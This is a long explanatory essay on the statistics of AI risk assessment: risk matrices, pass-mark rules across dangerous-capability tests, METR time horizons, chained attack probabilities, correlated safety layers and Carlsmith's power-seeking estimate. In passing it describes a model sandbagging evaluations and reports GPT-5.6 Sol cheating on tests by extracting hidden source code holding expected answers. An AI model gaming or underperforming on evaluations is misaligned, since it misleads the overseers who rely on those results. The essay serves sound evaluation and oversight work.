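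Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, examined the consequences in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He compared the ratings with expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. His simplest matrix divides probability and loss into two bands each. Suppose losses can reach $100 million, and the assessor counts probabilities above 50% and losses above $50 million as high. The risk is rated high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

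| Event | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Low |
| Y | 70% | $5 million | $3.5 million | Medium |

Y gets the higher rating although X is four times as large. X is fairly likely and fairly damaging but falls just short of both cutoffs.

In both of these events, the probability and the loss (as a share of $100 million) add up to 0.75. Among all events with that sum, every one rated medium has an expected loss below $12.5 million, and every one rated low has an expected loss of at least $12.5 million. Someone who always dealt with the higher-rated of these risks first would do worse than someone who tossed a coin. Cox concluded that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likely events tend to do less damage. Many AI risks may follow this pattern, since chatbots make minor mistakes every day and catastrophes would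 presumably be rare.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously order fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The lowest band of likelihood normally starts at zero, so each of its cells includes events with almost no expected loss, however severe they are. Cox showed that none of these cells can be red, even if the only requirement is that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. It seems sensible to colour a rare catastrophe red anyway, so that somebody looks at it, but the colours then no longer rank risks by expected loss.

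The main argument for keeping matrices is that quantitative estimates need numbers that often don't exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) recommends quantitative estimates for AI risks that people can model. For some other risks, it considers the error bars unacceptably large and prefers systematic scenarios that clearly convey a level of risk. A precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. This is a good argument against false precision, but only a partial defense of matrices. An assessor who can't say whether a probability is 0.1% or 10% may not know which band to choose either, and marking several cells would be more honest.

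A better matrix design can limit these errors. If every band covers a factor of ten and the assessor numbers the bands in order, the sum of a risk's two band numbers indicates the rough size of its expected loss. Two risks with the same sum can still have expected losses that differ by a factor of almost 100. But if one risk's sum is at least two higher than another's, its expected loss is never smaller. Cox advised people to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements behind them, but didn't call for a ban.

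### Multiplying ratings

Adding works in that design because each number stands for a power of ten. In most matrices the numbers are only *ordinal*, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Many assessors multiply them anyway, but the product has no defined meaning, because other numbers would express the same order equally well and could rank the risks differently.

In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a product, engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*. A failure with ratings of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and one with 4, 4 and 4 gets 64, so the less severe failure ranks higher. If the engineers instead labeled the ten levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, the levels would stay in the same order, but the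 first failure would get 4,096 and the second 512, which reverses their ranking. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has a similar history. Version 3.1 turns ordered categories into numbers and multiplies several of them. For example, a flaw that attackers can exploit over a network gets 0.85, and one that requires physical access gets 0.2. In *Towards Improving CVSS*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2018) objected that nobody had justified the formula or the step from categories to numbers. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the multiplication with scores based on experts' ranking of 270 groups of vulnerabilities by severity.

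Scoring methods for AI have returned to arithmetic. In 2025, the security organization OWASP published a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System (version 0.5) that adapts CVSS to AI agents. The assessor rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten traits, such as autonomy and memory, then averages the total with the flaw's CVSS score. A further multiplier reflects whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw. Before this multiplier is applied, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 gets 6.5 in an agent whose traits add up to 4, which moves it from critical to medium on the CVSS bands. The traits are supposed to represent extra danger, but here they lower the score because the formula treats a trait total of 4 out of 10 as comparable to a severity of 4 out of 10.

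Some templates for documenting AI systems multiply a likelihood rating from 1 to 5 by the worst of four impact ratings, and typically require specific countermeasures when the product is 12 or more. Using the worst impact rating keeps a minor operational effect from hiding a catastrophic effect on people's rights, but multiplying by likelihood can hide it again. An unlikely event (2) with the worst possible impact (5) scores 10, and a manager may sign it off, while a likely event (4) with a moderate impact (3) scores 12 and needs countermeasures.

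Averaging letter grades involves the same kind of assumption in a milder form. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 points and the step from D- to D only 0.3. These values are a convention from American schools, and nobody has measured whether they fit AI safety. The choice of values affects the companies' averages and how many of them fail. But when we average the published domain letters with equal weights, any other set of numbers that rises from F to A+ puts the nine companies in the same order, with Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

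## Setting pass marks across several dangerous-capability tests

A cutoff has larger consequences when a company has promised to act on it. The leading AI developers' safety frameworks define levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and call for safeguards once a model reaches them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry group has a framework covering advanced cyber threats, but the thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate.

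No single test directly measures whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Developers therefore run several tests, each of which approximates part of the danger, and set a mark for some or all of them. A model that reaches a mark has shown a worrying skill. If it reaches some marks but not others, the developer needs a way to deal with the mixed results.

### Any test, every test, or judgement

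Under an *any-trigger rule*, the developer adds safeguards if the model reaches the mark on at least one test. Under an *all-trigger rule*, it adds them only if the model reaches the mark on every test. The third option is overall judgement, in which a group weighs the results and decides without a formula.

Both fixed rules can turn respectable tests into a poor decision. Suppose each of k tests triggers for a harmless model with probability a and for a dangerous one with probability d. If the tests err independently,

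$$P(\text{any triggers} \mid \text{harmless}) = 1-(1-a)^k, \qquad P(\text{all trigger} \mid \text{dangerous}) = d^k$$

If ten independent tests each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, a rule that flags a model when any test triggers will flag 40% of harmless models. If five independent tests each catch 80% of dangerous models, a rule that flags a model only when all five trigger will catch just 33% of dangerous models.

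Real tests rarely err independently. They may draw on the same knowledge, or the developer may give the model poor tools in all of them. A model that deliberately underperforms would probably do so on every test. Suppose that in half of all cases all the tests share one result, and in the other half their results are independent. The results of any two tests then have a correlation of 0.5. The table compares the rules for five such tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%.

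| Rule | Harmless models flagged, independent | Dangerous models flagged, independent | Harmless models flagged, correlation 0.5 | Dangerous models flagged, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five | 23% | 99.97% | 14% | 90% |
| At least two of five | 2% | 99% | 4% | 90% |
| All five | under 0.001% | 33% | 2.5% | 56% |

Both of the original figures improve when the tests are correlated. The any-trigger rule's false-alarm rate with ten tests falls from 40% to 23%, and the all-trigger rule's detection rate with five tests rises from 33% to 56%. If the tests were perfectly correlated, the rates would be 5% and 80%, the same as for a single test.

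But correlation between tests also removes much of the any-trigger rule's protection. The rule misses one dangerous model in 3,125 when the tests are independent, and one in ten when their correlation is 0.5. A developer who adds a sixth written biology exam to five others may therefore gain very little. In practice, nobody knows these rates precisely, because there is no large collection of models known to be dangerous to measure them on.

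### Five near misses

Pass marks also discard the distance between a score and the mark, as letter grades do. Suppose harmless models average 54 on each of five tests and dangerous ones average 78, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A mark of 70 gives roughly the error rates used above. A model that scores 68 on all five tests is not flagged under either rule.

Yet a dangerous model is about 1.6 times as likely as a harmless one to score 68 on a test. If the scores are independent, it is 11 times as likely to score 68 on all five. An assessor who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to 55%. Another model that scores 71 on one test and 40 on the other four would trigger the any-trigger rule, although its results as a whole strongly suggest that it is harmless.

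Averaging would handle both models better, provided the five tests measure the same ability. If each test covers a different route to serious harm, one high score is enough to justify safeguards whatever the other scores are, so the any-trigger rule makes more sense. An all-trigger rule suits abilities that an attacker needs together and can't get elsewhere. Even then, a model just below every mark may give a little help at each stage of an attack, and those gains can multiply. The scores don't show how the tests relate to the threat, so the developer has to know this before choosing a rule.

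### What the frameworks write down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines these levels in words rather than by scores. For self-improvement, for example, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, notes that the document doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI has therefore specified what follows from reaching a level, but it largely leaves how to combine test results to judgement. OpenAI (2026) kept this framework as its foundation when it explained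 in May how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie capability levels more firmly to consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version listed the safeguards required at each level, and that the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes procedures for external review of those reports. Estimating the size of the risk is closer to the real question than checking whether a score has passed a mark, but it takes more judgement.

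Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now reaches it if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but it also seems harder to satisfy, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the world's best specialists. The same test results could therefore lead to a different verdict. Neither wording specifies a test score, so someone has to judge whether the biology results in a system card, the safety report published with a model, show that the model has reached the threshold.

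Google DeepMind uses a fixed threshold to flag a model and judgement to decide whether its risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags that a model may be close to a Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) later said that these evaluations feed into a holistic assessment and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

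This division of labour makes statistical sense. A false-alarm rate of 40% is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look, though it would be intolerable if every alarm stopped a release. The design protects against missed dangers only if the closer look uses evidence that doesn't share the first tests' weaknesses.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, must write their own rule for deciding whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They have to define measurable risk tiers, or other suitable criteria, explain how they use them, and allow a safety margin. The Code prescribes no formula for combining test results, so two companies could follow it with opposite rules. But explaining the rule in advance makes it harder for a company to change it quietly after seeing the results.

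### Mixed results in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, got mixed results when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June (METR, 2026). The model solved some of METR's 38 hardest software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

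A rule that triggered on any record-breaking result would have flagged Mythos 5, but one that required success on every kind of task would have cleared it. METR instead combined the tests with background trends and some information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

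Judgements like these can differ even when people share the evidence. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic later gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

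### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes one of the best-known single numbers in AI, and that number depends directly on a cutoff. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a chosen probability. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

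$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the time at which success equals q gives the horizon:

$$h_q = 2^{\,\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve, so the formula gives the horizon at any other success level.

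| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

All five come from the same test runs of the same model. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 50% level is easier to measure and makes for a more impressive headline, but most employers wouldn't accept a 50% success rate as reliable work. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% level doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each two-hour task.

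The cutoff can also change how models rank. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the 80% record of 20 minutes, so Grok 4 must have been below them. The rankings can differ because METR gives each model its own slope β. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the cutoff couldn't affect the ranking. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the shared-slope version also predicts held-out results better on nearly all their measures.

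Horizons have grown a great deal since GPT-5. METR published results on an updated set of tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour week and the slope is the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would be a little over seven hours.

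### How firm the horizon is

Weights also affect the horizon. The earlier version of the suite that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed has 228 tasks in 79 families, and METR reduces the influence of large families by weighting each family in proportion to the square root of its size. Suppose that a suite has 20 two-hour tasks, with 16 in one family and the other four each in a family of its own. A model solves all 16 tasks in the large family and one of the other four. Its success rate is 85% if every task counts equally, 62.5% with square-root weights, and 40% if every family counts equally. Taken alone, these results would make the model's 80% horizon longer than two hours if tasks count equally, and its 50% horizon shorter than two hours if families count equally.

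METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models solved most of the suite. Correcting a mistake in one part of the curve-fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Around the same time, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the remaining long tasks could separate one strong model from another. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

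Nguyen and Fithian question the time-horizon scale. For 29% of the tasks, the human time comes from an expert's estimate instead of successful timed attempts. They also replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

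In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged but changes when a model crosses a fixed threshold. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by more than four months.

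How evaluators score doubtful runs can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
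| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

If a framework had required new safeguards at 40 hours, whether the model needed them would have depended on how cheating was treated. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

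### Fixed rules against discretion

METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good argument for using judgement. A rule that accepted the time horizon without question would not have been sensible, and METR could set the number aside only because no such rule bound it. Fixed pass marks also become less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes a test, a rule that flags a model for passing any one test will flag them all, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. For example, METR's hardest ready-made tasks became too easy for Mythos 5.

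A proxy can also fail while its scores still look informative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Some gap is unsurprising because METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than ordinary work, but a gap this large would make the extrapolated horizons a poor basis for an automatic trigger.

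Relying on a company's judgement is risky because the company usually wants to release the model. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Saturated tests make this worse. If a company can dismiss every alarm because the test has become too easy, and then clear the model based on staff opinion, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was sound or just convenient for the company.

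External evaluators provide only limited help. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A developer could combine the two approaches by committing in advance to add safeguards whenever any test triggers them, and allowing people to overrule the trigger only with published reasons and evidence of a different kind from the test that set it off. People could still add safeguards when no test had triggered them, as they should for a model with five near misses. This would lead to some unnecessary safeguards, perhaps many with ten imperfect tests. For most of the dangers in these frameworks, that seems a better error than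 leaving out necessary safeguards.

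## Combining the steps of a threat or the layers of a defence

A model that reaches the pass mark on a dangerous-capability test causes harm only if someone misuses it and completes a series of steps, and the safeguards fail. To estimate this risk, analysts break the path to harm into parts, estimate a probability for each, and multiply the probabilities. The product can be wrong by a factor of ten or more even when each probability is accurate, usually because the parts depend on one another.

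### Multiplying the steps of an attack

If an attack succeeds only when all of its n steps succeed,

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(s_1)\cdot P(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots P(s_n \mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability after the first has to be the success rate among attackers who have completed all the earlier steps. The formula is then exact however closely the steps are related, but if it uses success rates for attackers in general, it is correct only if the steps are independent.

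Suppose that half of a group of attackers are experts, who complete any step 90% of the time, and half are novices, who complete any step 10% of the time. If the whole group tried each of five steps, half would succeed at each, and multiplying the five rates would give a 3.1% chance of completing them all. But most novices fail the first step, so experts make up 90% of those who reach the second, and the success rate there is 82%. It rises to 89% at the third step and 90% at the last two. Multiplying these rates gives the correct chance, 29.5%. The 50% rates are accurate for the whole group, but not for the attackers who reach the later steps.

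Dependence can also make the product of the general success rates too high. For example, completing an early step may alert the defenders and make the later steps harder.

Small gains at each step of an attack multiply. If AI raises the probability of each of five steps from 50% to 65%, the attack's chance of success rises from 3.1% to 11.6%. That is a 3.7-fold increase, although the probability of each step rose by a factor of only 1.3. With ten steps, the same gains would multiply the chance of success by almost 14. An evaluator who tests the steps separately may see only modest improvements.

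The opposite mistake is to overlook a step that AI can't help with. Suppose an attack requires five steps, four with a 50% chance of success each and the fifth with a 2% chance. Even if AI made the first four certain, the attack would succeed only 2% of the time. The average of the five probabilities would rise from 40% to 80%, which is one reason not to average the probabilities of steps that an attacker needs in sequence. The bottleneck limits the size of the risk, but not necessarily the relative increase. In this example, the attack would become 16 times as likely, because its original chance was only 0.125%.

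Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe such bottlenecks in biological threats, where AI may supply information while physical steps remain difficult. They also point out that some stages have alternative routes. If an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the stage succeeds 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. An analyst who multiplies by 10% for that stage will underestimate the risk.

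### Layers that share their failures

A dangerous case gets through a chain of safeguards only if every layer misses it. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous cases together miss 0.1% if they fail independently. If all three miss the same cases, together they miss 10%, the same as one layer alone.

When an assessor knows the separate probabilities but not how the events are related, the probability that all n events happen has these limits:

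$$\max\big(0,\ p_1+\dots+p_n-(n-1)\big)\ \le\ P(\text{all}) \le\ \min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

The upper limit holds because the events can't all happen together more often than the rarest of them happens alone or with others. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure rates. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, their failure rates add up to 50%, so the whole chain succeeds at least half the time, even if no two failures ever coincide. The chain's success rate is therefore between 50% and 90%, and it would be 59% if the steps were independent. For five steps at 50%, the range is 0% to 50%, which is too wide for most decisions.

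For the three safeguards, the range is 0% to 10%. The lower end is possible if the layers complement each other so well that no case gets past all of them. Independence therefore falls between the best and worst cases.

Reliability engineers often narrow the range with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables all components at once, such as a power cut, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n layers fails with probability q,

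$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^n$$

According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, this model has become the de facto one for common-cause failures because IEC 61508, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, considers it. If the three layers share a tenth of their failures, the common cause contributes 1% and independent failures contribute only 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

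| Set-up | Cases that get past every layer |
|---|---|
| Three layers, 10% missed by each, β = 10% | 1.07% |
| The same with a fourth layer | 1.01% |
| Three layers, 5% missed by each, β = 10% | 0.51% |
| Three layers, 10% missed by each, β = 1% | 0.20% |

Making the layers less alike helps much more than adding another layer of the same kind, which has little effect. The model is crude because a real cause might disable only two of three layers. Someone also still has to estimate β.

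An assessor can avoid guessing β by testing the layers in sequence. In the table's first set-up, about 100 of 1,000 dangerous test cases would get past the first layer, about 18 of those would get past the second, and about 11 would get past the third. The second layer misses 18% of the cases that reach it and the third misses about 60%, but testing each layer on its own fresh sample would show a miss rate of only 10%.

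### Common weaknesses in AI safety measures

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others still work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the layers being independent. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

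Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which they might fail. The techniques range from training on human feedback to having AI systems debate each other. The conditions include sudden jumps in AI capability and developers who are unwilling to accept the cost of safety, either of which could undermine several very different techniques at once. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions but also differ noticeably. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can guide research but doesn't provide a value for β.

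They also argue that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a better one if it fails in different situations. For example, suppose the first layer misses 10% of cases. If a second layer misses 5%, and the first layer also misses all of those cases, the two together miss 5%. If the second layer instead misses 20%, independently of the first, the two together miss 2%.

Using similar AI models for several safety jobs is an obvious source of shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that generative models write, defend and test. If the models for all three jobs come from the same source, they may miss the same defects. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

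Better models could therefore make a weaker defence. Suppose new models halve the miss rate of each of three layers from 10% to 5%, but the share of those misses common to all three layers rises from 10% to 30%. The combined miss rate then rises from 1.07% to 1.50%, even though separate tests would show that every layer had improved.

### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scores safety frameworks, has published some of the most detailed AI risk models that chain steps. Its early study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a single cyberattack scenario with six parts, including three conditional probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by states.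 For each one, they calculate

$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The probability of success is itself calculated by multiplying the probabilities of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 tactics.

Experts estimate these numbers for the models, using benchmark results. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software flaws. They described the hardest task that an AI model could complete and asked experts how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step after completing the previous one. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those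 two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

This takes a lot of work. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, nine experts each had to make 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. To save effort, they didn't ask the human experts about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The success rate of such a step can rise by a factor of at most 1.18, but three such steps together could raise the total by a factor of 1.6.

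To carry the uncertainty through to the result, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to every estimate and ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. All the values in each round came from the same expert, which matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps 40% and another gives each 80%. Their products are 1% and 33%, which average 17%. Averaging the two experts at every step before multiplying would give 0.6⁵, or 8%.

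In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the estimated harm. No single factor was the main driver across the scenarios. The researchers measured this with Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among contributors. When factors are multiplied, each one's share of the credit depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made success 1.5 times as likely, the number of attackers would get 63% of the credit. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The uncertainty had no dominant source either, so learning the true value of one factor would leave much of the uncertainty.

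The ransomware scenario shows that agreement on some components does not guarantee agreement on the total. The simulated experts' estimates of the step probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten because these differences multiply. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times smaller.

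In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers used the best available AI. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, some of which had a long tail of high values. Cutting off such a tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the estimated drop in harm probably comes from the shape of the ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

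*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and calls this assumption "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Asking for conditional probabilities or linking several steps to the same benchmark accounts for some of this dependence, but errors in the estimates can still be correlated. Modelling every relationship quickly becomes impractical, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The extra estimates may also be so uncertain that they make the result worse.

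Jackson and colleagues add that many models may give only a lower limit on the total risk, since nobody can list every scenario. The models also can't be checked against the catastrophes they describe, because those haven't happened. The researchers suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the expected damage but the same ranking of countermeasures, a decision-maker can still use the ranking.

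### The dispute over many-stage estimates

The best-known chained estimate in AI safety is Joe Carlsmith's from 2021. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
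| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
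| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. The summary *power seeking ai and existential risk* reports that he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. A small change of opinion is enough to produce that increase. The geometric mean of the six probabilities is 61%, and raising it to 68% would double the product.

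Critics charged him with the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The charge is that dividing a claim into many stages tends to lower the estimate whatever the truth is. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and someone who never goes above 90% can't get above 59% with five stages or 35% with ten. People may also forget that the later stages are more likely if the early ones have happened, as with the attackers who reached step two. And a chain counts only one route to the conclusion, which could come true even if one of the stages didn't.

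A critical commenter on Carlsmith's *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* had a very different estimate and suggested the fallacy as a first guess at the reason. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made his own quick chained estimate of 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thought even this was a bit low, partly because he hadn't properly allowed for the fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen without all of his stages.

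Carlsmith accepted that the worry was reasonable but didn't think the solution was to stop dividing claims into parts. An undivided estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises and also in reverse, as an argument that there would be no catastrophe. The reversal is a useful check because the supposed bias would then raise the estimated chance of catastrophe instead of lowering it. If safety also requires five things to go right, and each is given a 50% chance, the chance of safety is 3% and the chance of catastrophe is 97%. Estimates from the two directions should add up to 100%, and if they fall well short, at least one chain probably gives its own conclusion too low a probability. The check doesn't fully account for alternative routes, which have to be calculated as separate chains.

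The fallacy is a risk for anyone who estimates probabilities by intuition, but that doesn't show that a particular low estimate is wrong. An average of 61% per stage doesn't obviously result from avoiding high numbers. Six stages would have to average 96% to reach Soares's 77%. Soares took the gap between 5% and 77% as a sign of substantial disagreement about AI, beyond any disagreement about method.

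### Testing the whole chain

For some threats, evaluators can let an AI system attempt the whole sequence of steps and count how often it finishes. They then don't need to estimate how the steps depend on one another, because each run already includes the effects of earlier mistakes and recoveries.

Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

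| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, have the same step score, but Mythos Preview finished three times as often. If both averages come from the ten runs in the table, GPT-5.5's eight failed runs completed 19.5 steps on average, and Mythos Preview's four failed runs completed only 7. An average can't distinguish a model that usually gets stuck late from one that either fails early or finishes.

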